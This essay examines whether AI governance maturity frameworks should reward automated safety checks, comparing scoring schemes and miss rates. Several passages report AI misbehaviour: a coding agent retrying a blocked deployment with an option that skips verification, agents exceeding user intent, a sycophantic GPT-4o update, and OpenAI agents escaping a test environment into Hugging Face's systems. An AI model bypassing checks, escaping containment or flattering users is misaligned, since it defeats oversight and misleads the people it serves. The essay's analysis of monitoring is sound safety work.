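# Should automating safety checks count as progress in AI governance maturity?

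## What maturity frameworks and automated safety checks are

A maturity framework assigns an organisation a level or grade based on its practices. The best-known one comes from software engineering in the 1980s. Versions now exist for cybersecurity, human resources, data ethics and AI governance, meaning the rules, roles and procedures by which an organisation controls the AI systems it builds or uses. A safety check is any procedure for finding out whether an AI system, or one of its actions, is unsafe. Many AI governance frameworks give more points for a safety check when a machine performs it than when a person does. Whether organisations deserve the extra points depends on what the machine has taken over and how often it is wrong.

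### The five-level ladder

The ladder began as a procurement tool. In November 1986 the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University that the US Department of Defense sponsors, started work on a method by which the federal government could assess its software contractors. Watts Humphrey, who led the work, had come from IBM, where colleagues under his direction had adapted a grid from Philip Crosby's 1979 book *Quality Is Free*. Crosby's grid described five stages in the way a company takes up quality practices. Humphrey (1987), in *Characterizing the Software Process*, turned it into five levels of "process maturity", and Paulk, Curtis and colleagues (1993), in *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1*, gave the levels the form that later frameworks have mostly copied:

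1. *Initial*: work is ad hoc, and success depends on individual effort.
2. *Repeatable*: basic project management lets a team repeat an earlier success on a similar project.
3. *Defined*: the organisation has a documented standard process, and every project uses a version of it.
4. *Managed*: the organisation measures its process and the quality of its products in numbers.
5. *Optimizing*: it uses those numbers to keep improving the process.

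Automation had a narrow place in this framework from the start. Humphrey made "automatic support for gathering process data" one of two requirements for reaching the top level, reasoning that people who collect data by hand make errors and leave things out. But he favored human code review over testing for finding bugs. His rule of thumb was that colleagues reading through code needed one to four working hours to find and fix a bug, compared with 15 to 20 hours by ordinary testing, and he kept testing mainly as a safeguard against human slips. He also warned managers not to use the process data to compare projects or people, because few people report reliably on their own performance and the data would deteriorate.

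That warning was in some tension with the model's purpose. Paulk and colleagues describe two uses of the same five levels. In an *assessment*, a trained team works openly with an organisation's staff to find out what to improve. In an *evaluation*, a team works more like auditors, and its findings help a government agency choose a contractor or set an award fee. In both, the team starts with a questionnaire, then visits the site to conduct interviews and read documents before reaching its findings. Paulk and colleagues complained that users too often mistook the questionnaire for the model itself. They also acknowledged that so few organisations had reached levels 4 and 5 that the institute had defined those levels partly by analogy with other industries.

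The model's successor, Capability Maturity Model Integration, is now a condition of many US government contracts.

### Maturity scores for AI, and who reads them

AI maturity frameworks keep the sequence of levels and usually simplify the appraisal. *The MITRE AI Maturity Model and Organizational Assessment Tool Guide* (Bloedorn, Kotras and colleagues, 2023) sets out five levels across 20 dimensions, including governance, transparency, and test and evaluation. The organisation answers one multiple-choice question per dimension, and a tool turns the answers into a score. The guide lists sample evidence for each level and warns that reaching the highest level in every dimension may not be practical or relevant.

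Other frameworks consist of statements that an assessor rates from 1 to 5 for accuracy. The guide *AI Governance Maturity Models 101* quotes one of them: "We document the system risk controls, including in third-party components." A company could truthfully give itself a 5 on this statement even if the controls it documents do not work. The guide acknowledges that many such models track whether policies and processes are in place, and that their effect on risk is hard to assess. *The CASE Framework* (2026) similarly observes that maturity models for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions of their own) measure whether governance activities exist and how widely an organisation has adopted them. A later section takes up the empirical question of whether higher maturity levels are nevertheless associated with fewer failures.

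Scores of this kind matter because people outside the engineering team rely on them, originally buyers and more recently insurers. In July 2026 the insurance broker Aon launched a diagnostic that assesses a client's overall AI maturity, lists its governance gaps and produces heat maps. *Aon's AI diagnostic targets the governance gap insurers are watching* (Rosanes, 2026) reported the launch alongside research by Willis, another broker, which found that firms without documented AI governance now face refusals of cover at renewal. Aon's head of risk consulting, Richard Waterer, said that boards and regulators expect a clearer view of how companies deploy AI. A director or an underwriter generally sees the level and perhaps a chart, and is unlikely to have watched the safety checks run.

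### Four kinds of automated check

An *automated evaluation* is a set of test cases that software runs on a model and scores without human involvement. A company might keep 400 requests for dangerous instructions, send them to each new version of its chatbot, and have a script count the refusals. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, recommends such tests in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* because teams without them tend to discover problems only after release, when fixing one failure creates others.

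A short script can count refusals, but it can't judge whether a long reply is manipulative or whether an agent's action did serious harm. For these judgments, developers use an *AI grader*, a language model that scores another model's output (papers often call it an LLM judge). In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), for example, Anthropic had a model rate sessions of its coding agent that a safety system had flagged, scoring the severity of the harm in each from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file counted as 0, deleting rows from a live database as 7, and leaking a company's entire source code as 10. On a separate scale, the model rated how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

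A *CI gate* is an automatic test that blocks a software release if the test fails. CI stands for continuous integration, the practice of merging and testing code changes many times a day. A bank could set a gate that blocks any new version of its chatbot that reveals an account number in even one of 300 test conversations. A gate's strength depends on the rules for bypassing it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from the company's own log in which a deployment command failed an automatic pre-check and the coding agent tried again with an option that skips verification.

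Auto mode is a *permission classifier*, a model that allows or blocks an AI agent's actions in place of a human approval prompt. The agent, Claude Code, originally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Users accepted 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic concluded that many had stopped paying close attention. In auto mode, routine actions such as reading a file proceed without review, and the classifier decides whether to allow riskier ones. For example, if a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel copies of a code base) and it starts deleting branches on the shared server, the classifier should block the deletion, since the user may have meant only the copies on the local machine. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

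### Running, judging and acting

"Automated" can refer to any of three jobs. A machine can *run* the check, so that it happens every time without anyone having to remember it. It can *judge* whether the result is unsafe. And it can *act* on that judgement by holding back a release or stopping a command. A permission classifier does all three. The AI grader in Anthropic's study of flagged sessions only judged, and people interpreted its ratings. An automated evaluation runs the tests and scores each answer, but the scores don't block anything unless someone connects them to a gate.

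One release decision shows how much the three jobs can differ. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too much. OpenAI withdrew the update after three days, according to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*. In its post-mortem, *Expanding on sycophancy*, OpenAI wrote that its offline evaluations, the tests it runs before release, "generally looked good". So did its A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the reactions. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had no deployment evaluation tracking sycophancy, and its reason for releasing the update anyway, "the positive signals from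 the users who tried out the model". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thinks the biggest mistake was giving automated evaluations and A/B tests more weight than the testers' impressions.

If a maturity framework gave points for running automated behavioural evaluations before every release, OpenAI would have deserved them, because the evaluations ran. A board member who read the score would probably have assumed that the tests could detect a harmful change in behaviour and that the release would stop if they did. But the tests could not detect sycophancy, because nobody had written one for it. People made the decision to launch, and they had to weigh favourable numbers against the doubts of a few testers. Automating that decision would not have helped, because a CI gate using the same evaluations would have let the update through without anyone having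 to consider those doubts.

### How a check can be wrong

Once a machine judges, its errors become a property of the check, and it is possible to measure them. Take an invented check that examines 1,000 actions of an AI agent, of which 20 are in fact unsafe:

| | Check flags the action | Check passes the action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action is unsafe | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Action is safe | 49 | 931 | 980 |

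The *miss rate* is the share of unsafe cases that the check passes as safe (false negatives), here 4 out of 20, or 20%. The *false alarm rate* is the share of safe cases that the check flags as unsafe (false positives), here 49 out of 980, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of the check's flags that are correct, here 16 out of 65, or about 25%.

A single accuracy figure doesn't show most of this. The invented check is correct on 947 of 1,000 actions. A check that passed every action without examining it would be correct on 980, even though its miss rate would be 100%.

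Precision also depends on how common unsafe actions are. If the same check, with the same miss rate and false alarm rate, examines 10,000 actions of which 20 are unsafe, it still catches 16 but now raises 499 false alarms, and its precision falls to 3%. A person reviewing those flags will find nothing wrong in 97 of every 100 and may soon stop examining them carefully.

Designers can usually make a check miss fewer dangerous actions by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. Anthropic measured its permission classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. A fast first stage, set to block when in doubt, missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding a slower second stage to reconsider whatever the first had flagged cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the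 miss rate to 17%. That is about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 30%. Even this rough estimate is much more informative than knowing only that a classifier is in place. *Validating* a check means measuring its miss rate and false alarm rate on cases where the right answer is already known, and an organisation can automate a check without ever validating it.

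### The question and three answers to it

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) cites an early scheme that openly places an organisation higher for automating its safety checks. The scheme, the ML Test Score of 2017, gives half a point for a test that people run by hand and a full point for an automated one.

One view is that automating safety checks deserves credit because a machine applies the same test to every case and every release, while people tire and skip steps. A second view is that automation weakens oversight because staff who no longer do the checking stop noticing what the tests leave out, and the organisation learns to pass the tests. A third view gives credit for automation only after someone has tested the check and shown that it catches what it should. Naik and colleagues adopt a related rule in their maturity model for AI agents, which has eight levels, from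 0 to 7 "stripes". A release can earn at most two stripes from documents and code, and anything higher requires a demonstration of the safety behaviours in actual runs.

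## How current frameworks award points for automation

The ML Test Score is the easiest of the frameworks to examine because its bonus for automation is an explicit number. Later frameworks mostly mention automation in their descriptions of the upper levels or in scattered checklist items, so readers have to calculate how much it is worth.

### Google's ML Test Score

*The ML Test Score*, by Breck, Cai and colleagues, lists 28 tests based on Google's experience of running machine-learning systems, such as those that predict which advertisements people will click. There are seven tests in each of four sections: data, model development, infrastructure, and monitoring after launch. Each test is a statement that should be true of the system, for example that engineers can quickly return to an earlier version of the model. Most concern general reliability, but one covers data privacy and another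 covers whether the model works differently for different groups of people.

A team earns half a point for a test if someone runs it by hand and then documents and circulates the results. It earns a full point if a system runs the test automatically "on a repeated basis". The team adds up its points within each section, and the final score is the lowest of the four totals, so the maximum is 7. Each range of scores has a short description. Four invented teams would fare as follows:

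| Team | Section totals | Score | Description of that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs all 28 tests by hand | 3.5, 3.5, 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5 | "Strong levels of automated testing and monitoring" |
| Automates three tests in each section, skips the rest | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | "Reasonably tested" |
| Automates all 28 tests | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | "Exceptional levels of automated testing and monitoring" |
| Automates the seven data tests, skips the rest | 7, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | "More of a research project than a productionized system" |

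A team that does everything by hand gets a description that praises its automated testing, even though it has none. This may just be a result of where the boundaries fall, since the same description covers every score above 3 and up to 5. Two infrastructure tests also explicitly call for automation. One requires a "fully automated" test of the whole pipeline, and the other requires an automated system to approve or veto each new model before it goes live. If the team earned nothing for doing those two by hand, its infrastructure total would be 2.5 and it would drop to "Reasonably tested". But the scoring rule offers half a point for every test done by hand, with no exception for these two.

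An automated test earns twice as many points as a manual one, but a team that runs all seven tests in each section by hand still outscores a team that automates three and skips four. The final score is the lowest section score, which further limits the advantage of automating. If the all-manual team automated every test in three of its four sections, its score would stay at 3.5. To score above 5, the threshold for the top description, it would have to automate at least four tests in every section, or sixteen in total.

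The rule awards points regardless of how good the tests are. Suppose one team sets its automatic gate to block any model that is wrong more than half the time. Every candidate passes, and the team gets a full point. On another team, an engineer compares each new model with the previous one by hand, stops two bad releases in a year and writes up the results, and that team gets half a point. Breck and colleagues advise teams that monitor input data to tune their alerts carefully to balance false positives against false negatives, but no points depend on following that advice.

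One of the 28 tests comes close to validating a check. Before launch, teams usually judge a model by offline measures, such as its error rate on stored data, and this test checks whether those measures predict how the model performs with real users. Breck and colleagues suggest releasing a deliberately worsened model to a small group of users. If the model does worse on the offline measure and users also respond worse to it, the team has some reason to trust the measure. But the test is worth one point, like the other 27, and a team could skip it and still score 6. It also judges the offline measures against engagement, user happiness and revenue, which it treats as the truth. For OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, the offline evaluations and the users' reactions agreed, but both were misleading.

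### What 36 Google teams scored

Breck and colleagues interviewed and scored 36 teams from across Google. Even though Google has a strong testing culture, no test was in place at more than 80% of the teams. For most tests, though, at least half the teams earned some credit.

Ease seems to have mattered more than importance in deciding which tests teams adopted. Many teams used canarying, giving a new model a small share of live traffic before a full launch, usually because their release software made it simple. One team without such software had tried it once and found it so painful that they said they would never do it again. Far fewer teams tested for training/serving skew, a mismatch between how a system computes its inputs in training and in live use. Breck and colleagues thought this was perhaps the most important test, and wrote that such mismatches had caused production problems at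 a wide range of teams. They deliberately gave both tests the same points, reasoning that priorities differ between teams, but a team seeking a higher score therefore has a reason to start with the tests its tools already support.

A team can earn some of the points through the tools it uses. Breck and colleagues scored a hypothetical system built on TFX, Google's platform for machine-learning pipelines, assuming its builders followed the standard recommendations, and rated it "reasonably tested". They had not yet measured a real system on TFX. A platform that runs sensible tests by default could well improve testing more than urging each team to write its own, but a score earned this way reflects the platform more than the team.

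The interviewers, working from a checklist, found gaps that no existing test had caught. One team had a thousand lines of untested code, all in one file, that produced its model's inputs. Another realised, when asked, that it could not tell if its worldwide service was giving poor predictions in a single country. A team working on speech said that its system could not be biased because "we just get vectors of numbers". When the interviewers asked how well it handled African American Vernacular English, the team agreed, after a long pause, that it had work to do. Several teams had assumed that a larger team upstream or downstream would notice any problem. The interviews also prompted some teams to automate checks that they had been doing by hand, so that they could run them more often.

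### CNCF's 65 checkboxes

The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which maintains open-source software for running applications in the cloud, announced its Automated Governance Maturity Model in 2025. CNCF gave the growing use of AI as a reason for the model. It said that AI systems now write code and form part of running applications, so organisations produce more output, faster, and need guardrails that can keep up. The model covers security and compliance in general and contains no items specific to AI.

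*Automated Governance Maturity Model*, by Flannery, Ignácio and colleagues, lists practices under four headings, and an organisation ticks the ones it already follows. The model has 65 boxes: 21 for policy, 17 for evaluation (finding out whether systems comply with policy), 11 for enforcement and 16 for audit. The overall grade depends on the percentage ticked, with at least 80% needed for an A, 65% for a B, 50% for a C and 35% for a D. Anything lower is an F. Flannery and colleagues weighted every box equally to keep the model quick to use and hard to fill in wrongly.

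Despite the model's name, only 13 of the 65 items explicitly call for something to happen automatically. An organisation that met only the other 52 would score exactly 80% and get an A. It could not do this entirely by hand, since some of those 52 also involve software, such as connecting evaluation tools to the release pipeline. Still, much of the grade depends on things like clear policies, a single owner for each policy and well-documented decisions.

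Equal weighting has some odd results. Automatically evaluating a service before anyone approves its deployment earns one box, the same as connecting the evaluation tools to meeting transcripts so that they can give feedback on ideas during discussion. A single check can also fill several boxes. Suppose a company scans each release of its AI agent for leaked passwords. The scan runs before deployment and again every day, it plugs into the release pipeline, the company keeps past results, and the pipeline automatically stores evidence for auditors. That could justify five ticks, or almost 8 percentage points, about half the width of a grade. If the company changed its password format last year without updating the scan, the scan might now miss every leaked password, but the company would keep all five ticks.

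None of the 65 items requires a measured miss rate. The closest is that evaluations should improve "using the scientific method, and not solely based on opinions". A company could meet this by planting known violations and counting how many its tools found, but it could also meet it with a careful experiment on how to make the tools faster. Another item requires regular reviews of each control's return on investment. To do that properly, a company would need some idea of what the control catches, although the item mentions only removing controls that add needless complexity or overhead. Under a record-keeping item, it should always be possible to tell whether an evaluation was manual or automated. An outsider with that information could at least ask how much the automated evaluations miss.

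Flannery and colleagues warn that it is easy to adopt controls or collect data that are "not relevant to a situation, but feel like progress". Their scoring has no safeguard against this, because organisations assess themselves and can tick off a practice as long as it exists.

### SANS and its caps

The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, published its AI Security Maturity Model in May 2026. At the launch, SANS quoted the model's author, Chris Cochran, as saying that security leaders had read the global AI standards and "still did not know what to do on Monday morning". The SANS self-assessment, *How mature is your AI security posture?* (2026), has 15 questions, five for each of three "pillars". *Protect* covers the security of the organisation's own AI systems, *Utilize* covers its security team's use of AI, and *Govern* covers policy and oversight. Answers run from 0 to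 5, and the result is one of five stages.

Automation appears mostly near the top of the scale. The question on adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attacks on one's own systems to find their weaknesses, shows the pattern:

- **0–1:** The organisation does no testing specific to AI.
- **2:** Ordinary security tests include AI systems but don't examine them deeply.
- **3:** The organisation imitates basic attacks and maps its defences to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI.
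- **4:** It has a dedicated AI red team (people whose job is to attack the system), automated adversarial tests in its release pipeline, and coverage of every stage of an attack in ATLAS.
- **5:** "Continuous adversarial validation; autonomous detection of novel techniques."

Level 4 requires a human team as well as automated tests, so a company can't reach it just by buying a scanner. Level 5 no longer mentions people, though an organisation would presumably keep its red team. The scale's main weakness is that it covers how an organisation tests but not the results. An adversarial test measures how often a defence fails. If a company launches 200 simulated attacks and 80 get through, its defences have a miss rate of 40% on those attacks. Under the question's wording, that company could claim level 4 or 5 for running the attacks every day, even if it never reduced the number that got through.

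SANS does ask for measured performance elsewhere, mainly in the Utilize pillar. Level 4 for AI that detects intruders includes "detection accuracy measured", and level 4 for automated response allows a system to act alone only in "validated scenarios". At level 4 for vendors' AI products, the organisation must track the results of its validation and hold vendors to measured standards. Asking the same of automated tests on the organisation's own AI systems would be a small step. The Protect pillar comes closest to this at level 5 for secure development, which includes "chaos engineering", the practice of deliberately breaking parts of a system to see whether the rest keeps working.

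Under a further rule, respondents who can describe a capability but can't point to "a document, policy, or metric" should give themselves at most a 2. This is stricter than CNCF's checkboxes, but respondents apply the rule to themselves. It is also fairly easy to satisfy, because a document showing that a test exists counts as evidence, just as a measurement of what the test misses would.

Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* argues that almost all AI security assessments depend too heavily on self-report. Cycode, which sells security software, cites survey data in which 90% of organisations claimed to have visibility of their AI use, while 59% confirmed or suspected that staff were using unapproved AI tools. It recommends leaving a level blank unless a named person can produce the proof within one business day. For the claim "we enforce AI policy", the proof includes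 a log of what the tools blocked last month. Cycode's own products generate such records, but the suggestion is sensible because a log is much harder to fake than an answer from memory. However, a log of blocked actions omits the unsafe actions that the tools failed to block. For the invented check in the previous section, it would contain all 65 actions that the check blocked but none of the four unsafe ones that it let through.

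Once the organisation has answered all 15 questions, SANS combines the pillars into a weighted score. The weights depend on the industry, and in most of them Protect and Govern count for more than Utilize. Two caps then apply:

- Under the *governance floor rule*, the overall stage can be at most one above the Govern stage.
- Under the *minimum pillar rule*, it can be at most one above the lowest pillar, whichever that is.

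A company that scores 5 for Protect, 5 for Utilize and 2 for Govern has an average of 4 with equal weights. The governance floor rule and the minimum pillar rule each lower that to 3. Leaving aside any effects of rounding, the governance floor rule never changes a result by itself. Govern can't be lower than the lowest pillar, so a company that satisfies the minimum pillar rule also satisfies the governance floor rule. SANS may have stated the governance rule separately for emphasis.

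The caps limit what automation can earn. A company with continuous automated testing and AI-driven defences, but no committee with the authority to make decisions about AI and no proper risk register, can't present itself as a stage 4 or 5 organisation. But the caps only work between pillars. If the tool averages the five answers within a pillar, a company that did no adversarial testing and scored 5 on the other four Protect questions would still have a 4 for Protect, and neither cap would apply.

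### OWASP's grid

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit best known for its lists of common software vulnerabilities. Its *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* includes an Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model for AI agents. The model replaces the single scale of maturity levels with a grid, where one axis is how well the organisation governs its agents and the other is what kind of agent it has deployed.

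Ariel Fogel, one of the report's leads, presented the model at a security conference in June 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) gives these governance levels:

- **Level 0:** The organisation doesn't recognise that agents bring risks of their own. It keeps few logs and has no specific policies.
- **Level 1:** It runs pilot projects under generic AI policies, with occasional red-teaming and no continuous monitoring.
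- **Level 2:** It has formal policies and a named owner, and a person must be involved in high-impact decisions. Monitoring is periodic.
- **Level 3:** Real-time dashboards track unusual behaviour, kill switches can pause an agent, and software enforces policies written in machine-readable form.

Mandatory human involvement thus belongs to level 2, and the step to level 3 consists largely of automation. Fogel reasoned that agents work at machine speed and scale, so monitoring has to keep up with them. A monthly log review is not much help against an agent that can delete a database in seconds. Level 3 also includes "risk-tiered workflows", which would let an organisation keep human approval for the riskiest actions, but its description doesn't require this.

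Infosecurity Magazine lists six types of agent: "shadow AI" (tools that staff use without the organisation's knowledge), assistants that a vendor fully controls, platforms that use the organisation's data but can't run arbitrary code, agents that staff put together without programming, agents that write and execute code, and agents that the organisation has built itself. Cycode describes a larger grid of nine types and five governance levels, in which a few types are off limits to organisations below level 3. Cycode adds that OWASP treats shadow AI as something an organisation can only eliminate, because it can't govern a tool it doesn't know about.

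To use the grid, an organisation finds the cell for each of its agents. Green means governance matches the deployment, yellow means the governance team may not have full oversight, and red means the agent is running without adequate governance. "Don't operate in the red cells," Fogel told the audience. An organisation can move an agent out of a yellow or red cell by investing in better controls, which are often automated, or by cutting back the agent's permissions until the existing controls are enough. For example, a company whose coding agent can change live systems might confine it to a test environment instead of buying a real-time monitoring system.

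This seems a better way to treat automation than a bonus that applies everywhere. A firm whose staff use nothing riskier than a vendor's writing assistant has little to gain from real-time dashboards, and the grid gives it no reason to buy them. But the levels have the same gap as the other frameworks. Level 3 includes kill switches but no drill to show that they stop an agent in time, and dashboards but no measurement of how much unusual behaviour they miss, so an agent could sit in a green cell because of a monitoring system that doesn't work.

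### The Cloud Security Alliance and automated grading

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that sets security standards for cloud services, published its own model in May 2026. It has twelve categories in three domains and five levels in the style of the 1980s software ladder. *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)* says the model is meant to help an organisation work out what to change in its security programme to defend the AI it already uses, and is neither a checklist of AI controls nor a measurement of any single AI project. Progress depends on "control objectives", which serve as performance indicators. The structure comes from an earlier cloud security model that, according to the Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model*, hundreds of organisations have used.

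An indicator of this sort could measure almost anything. "The company tests every model before release" and "the company's tests find at least 90% of planted faults" would both work as indicators, but only the second would tell a reader much about the quality of the tests. Cycode notes that a companion document lists what an assessor should examine for each objective, which gives outsiders firmer evidence than a ticked box. It also reports that the Alliance warns against aiming for level 5 in most categories. In Cycode's experience, this warning has usually been dropped by the time a maturity model reaches a steering committee, and the plan is to reach level 5.

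The Alliance has also automated part of the assessment itself. Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* sets out two levels of assurance for AI services. At the first, a company fills in a security questionnaire about its service and can submit it either directly or through Valid-AI-ted, a tool that scores it automatically and awards a badge. At the second, the company needs third-party assurance, such as certification to an international standard, and must also put its questionnaire through Valid-AI-ted. When the tool first appeared, for cloud services in general, Cloud Security Alliance (2025) described it as an automated quality check that uses a language model.

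An AI grader now helps decide which companies get a security badge. It may well be more consistent than a tired human reviewer, and it can detect vague or incomplete answers. But it grades a company's description of its controls, so a clear and thorough account of a control that doesn't work could score very well. That is why the third-party audit at the second level matters more than the automated score.

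### A vendor's rubric with AI graders as a level

Weights & Biases, which sells software for developing and evaluating AI models, describes five levels in *The AI governance maturity model*: *ad hoc*, *documented*, *operational*, *automated* and *adaptive*. An organisation at level 3 already has evaluation gates before each release. It reaches level 4 when "automated evaluation pipelines use LLM judges and red-teaming" and monitoring detects when a model's behaviour drifts after launch. The company advises organisations at levels 2 and 3 to automate the scoring of evaluations, which is also a service it sells.

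Most of the other frameworks award points for having a machine run a check or enforce a rule. This one promotes companies for letting a language model judge the results. That is a bigger step, because a scheduled script runs the same tests each time, while an AI grader can misjudge what it reads. A company whose staff read 300 chatbot conversations before each release would be at level 3. If it gave that work to an AI grader, it would be well on the way to level 4, even if the grader missed twice as many harmful replies as the staff had.

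Weights & Biases acknowledges two risks at level 4, "false confidence" in automation and "automation debt", which builds up when evaluations lag behind the systems they test. As a next step, it recommends using what happens in production to improve the evaluations and adding human gates for the highest-risk decisions. An organisation that follows the rubric therefore automates until it reaches level 4 and then brings back some human checks. The rubric's eight self-assessment questions cover matters such as whether approvals are part of the release pipeline and whether governance helps teams move faster, but none covers how often the graders are wrong.

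### What earns the points

The frameworks differ in how much credit they give for having a check, running it often, and showing that it catches what it should. None of them makes a measured miss rate a general condition for credit, and none has a limit like the two-stripe cap in Naik and colleagues' model for agents.

| Framework | Existence of a check | Frequency | Proven effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
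| ML Test Score (2017) | Half a point for a documented manual run | A further half-point for repeated automatic runs | One test in 28, on whether offline measures predict live results |
| CNCF Automated Governance Maturity Model (2025) | Yes, through most of the 65 boxes | Yes, for example daily automatic evaluation | No item on miss rates; one on improving evaluations scientifically |
| SANS AI Security Maturity Model (2026) | Yes, with evidence needed above stage 2 | Yes, with continuous testing at level 5 | In part: measured accuracy for AI that detects intruders, but not for adversarial tests |
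| OWASP Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model (2026) | Yes, relative to the type of agent deployed | Yes, from periodic to real-time monitoring | Not in the descriptions of levels 0 to 3 |
| Cloud Security Alliance AI Security Maturity Model (2026) | Yes, through control objectives | Depends on the objective | Depends on the objective |
| Weights & Biases governance model | Yes, with AI graders at level 4 | Yes, before releases and in production | No, though it names false confidence as a risk |

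## The case for counting automation as progress

Supporters of a bonus for automation can defend it even though the frameworks rarely require a miss rate. They would argue that many safety checks fail because nobody runs them, or because someone runs them too late or inconsistently. Automation helps with all of these problems even when it is no more accurate than a person. On this view, awarding points for automation encourages more teams to build automated checks.

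### Running on every release

Automation makes it easier to run checks often, and Breck and colleagues advise teams to run the ML Test Score's tests "the more frequently the better". Engineers have to fit manual checks around their other work. If a company releases a new version of its chatbot every week and one employee needs two days to test it by hand, the company will probably skip the test when that employee is ill or a customer is waiting. Manual routines also depend on the people who know them. Breck and colleagues describe a model that one engineer retrains by hand once or twice a year. If that engineer leaves, colleagues may struggle to repeat the process, because even careful instructions go out of date between runs. The same can happen with a safety test that someone runs by hand twice a year.

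FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, has built a pilot scheme on this argument. Companies traditionally described their security controls to FedRAMP one by one in prose. FedRAMP's *RFC-0006 20x Phase One Key Security Indicators*, a draft standard from April 2025, proposed that for simple services most of the assessment could "take place continuously via automated validation". Companies in the pilot would submit machine-readable evidence that they could regenerate on demand, so officials could see the service as it is today. FedRAMP also said that automatically producing and reviewing documents would not be enough, because the law calls for automating the assessment itself. The Cloud Security Alliance's Valid-AI-ted, which grades companies' written answers, would fall short of that standard.

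Running tests more often helps only if they can detect what has changed. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so running its evaluations of the GPT-4o update more often would not have helped. A supporter can reply that a missing test is easy to add. Once someone has written a sycophancy test, software can run it on every later release with little extra work, while each new item on a manual checklist takes up staff time at every release. An automated set of tests can therefore keep growing after staff are no longer willing to add to a manual one, but only if someone keeps looking for what it leaves out.

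### The same rule, and a record

An assessor who reads prose descriptions of security controls may find one company more persuasive than another with identical controls. FedRAMP wanted indicators that "resolved to true or false", such as whether a service encrypts all its network traffic. Software can often determine the answer from a system's settings. FedRAMP's draft also required companies to supply reasonable evidence for each answer, so that anyone who doubts a "true" can check the evidence.

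This argument assumes that someone can write the rule down correctly. FedRAMP's list of indicators also includes regularly reviewing system activity logs. Software can confirm that an employee opened the logs every Monday but can't easily check whether the employee read them, so a "true" for that indicator means much less than a "true" for encryption.

Consistency also spreads mistakes. If ten reviewers use their own judgement, one may notice a problem that the other nine miss, whereas a script that misses it once will miss it every time. The best reply is that a uniform mistake is easier to repair. Suppose a script wrongly accepts an obsolete encryption method. Once someone notices, the company can correct the rule and rerun it on every stored configuration to find the services that should have failed. If ten reviewers had each made different mistakes, someone would have to redo all their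 reviews. This works only if the company kept the configurations, and the argument is weaker for AI graders, which don't always give the same answer twice.

### How many reviewers a fleet of agents needs

Ariel Fogel argued for OWASP's top governance level on the basis of speed, saying that monitoring has to keep up with the agents. Infosecurity Magazine reports that in practice this means live baselines of normal behaviour, mechanisms that contain or stop an agent in real time, and short-lived credentials that let a company trace and limit each action.

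It is easy to calculate roughly how many people a company would need to review every action instead:

reviewers needed = (actions per day × seconds per review) ÷ seconds of reviewing per person per day

The table applies this to two fleets. The first belongs to an invented company, whose 200 coding agents each take 500 actions a day. The second has 10,000 agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) cites that many working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The other figures are assumptions: each agent in the second fleet takes one action a minute around the clock, a review takes 15 seconds, and a reviewer can concentrate for six hours a day.

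| | 200 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | 100,000 | 14.4 million |
| Hours needed to review every action | 417 | 60,000 |
| Reviewers needed | 70 | 10,000 |
| Reviewers needed if software flags 1% of actions and each flag takes three minutes | 9 | 1,200 |

The larger fleet would need one full-time reviewer per agent. Even if the assumptions overstate the workload tenfold, OpenAI would still need 1,000 people to read commands all day. Waiting for approval would also slow the agents down. An agent that takes an action every minute and then waits 15 seconds would get a fifth less done, even if a reviewer was always free.

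For the smaller fleet, the same correction brings the number down to seven people, which a bank might well pay for. The argument from volume is therefore close to decisive for the largest fleets but much weaker for a company with a few dozen agents. Automatic screening also doesn't remove the need for people. As the last row shows, the larger fleet still needs 1,200 of them at a flag rate of 1%, so someone has to keep false alarms low without letting dangerous actions through.

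The calculation treats the fleet of agents and their permissions as fixed. A company can also follow OWASP's other route by cutting its agents' permissions. A person may then need to review only the finished code. John Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the OWASP project behind the framework, worries about too much caution and told the same conference that "people hiding and not doing AI is a vulnerability".

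OpenAI has tried restricting what its agents can do. In July 2026 its agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then paused work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or use tools with possible internet access. It restarted each kind of work separately, once it had judged the work safe or changed it, and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Even a company with some of the most capable agents in the world was able to restrict them. A framework that gives points for automated monitoring but none for cutting permissions favours companies that gave their agents more power in the first place.

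### Halting a job within 35 seconds

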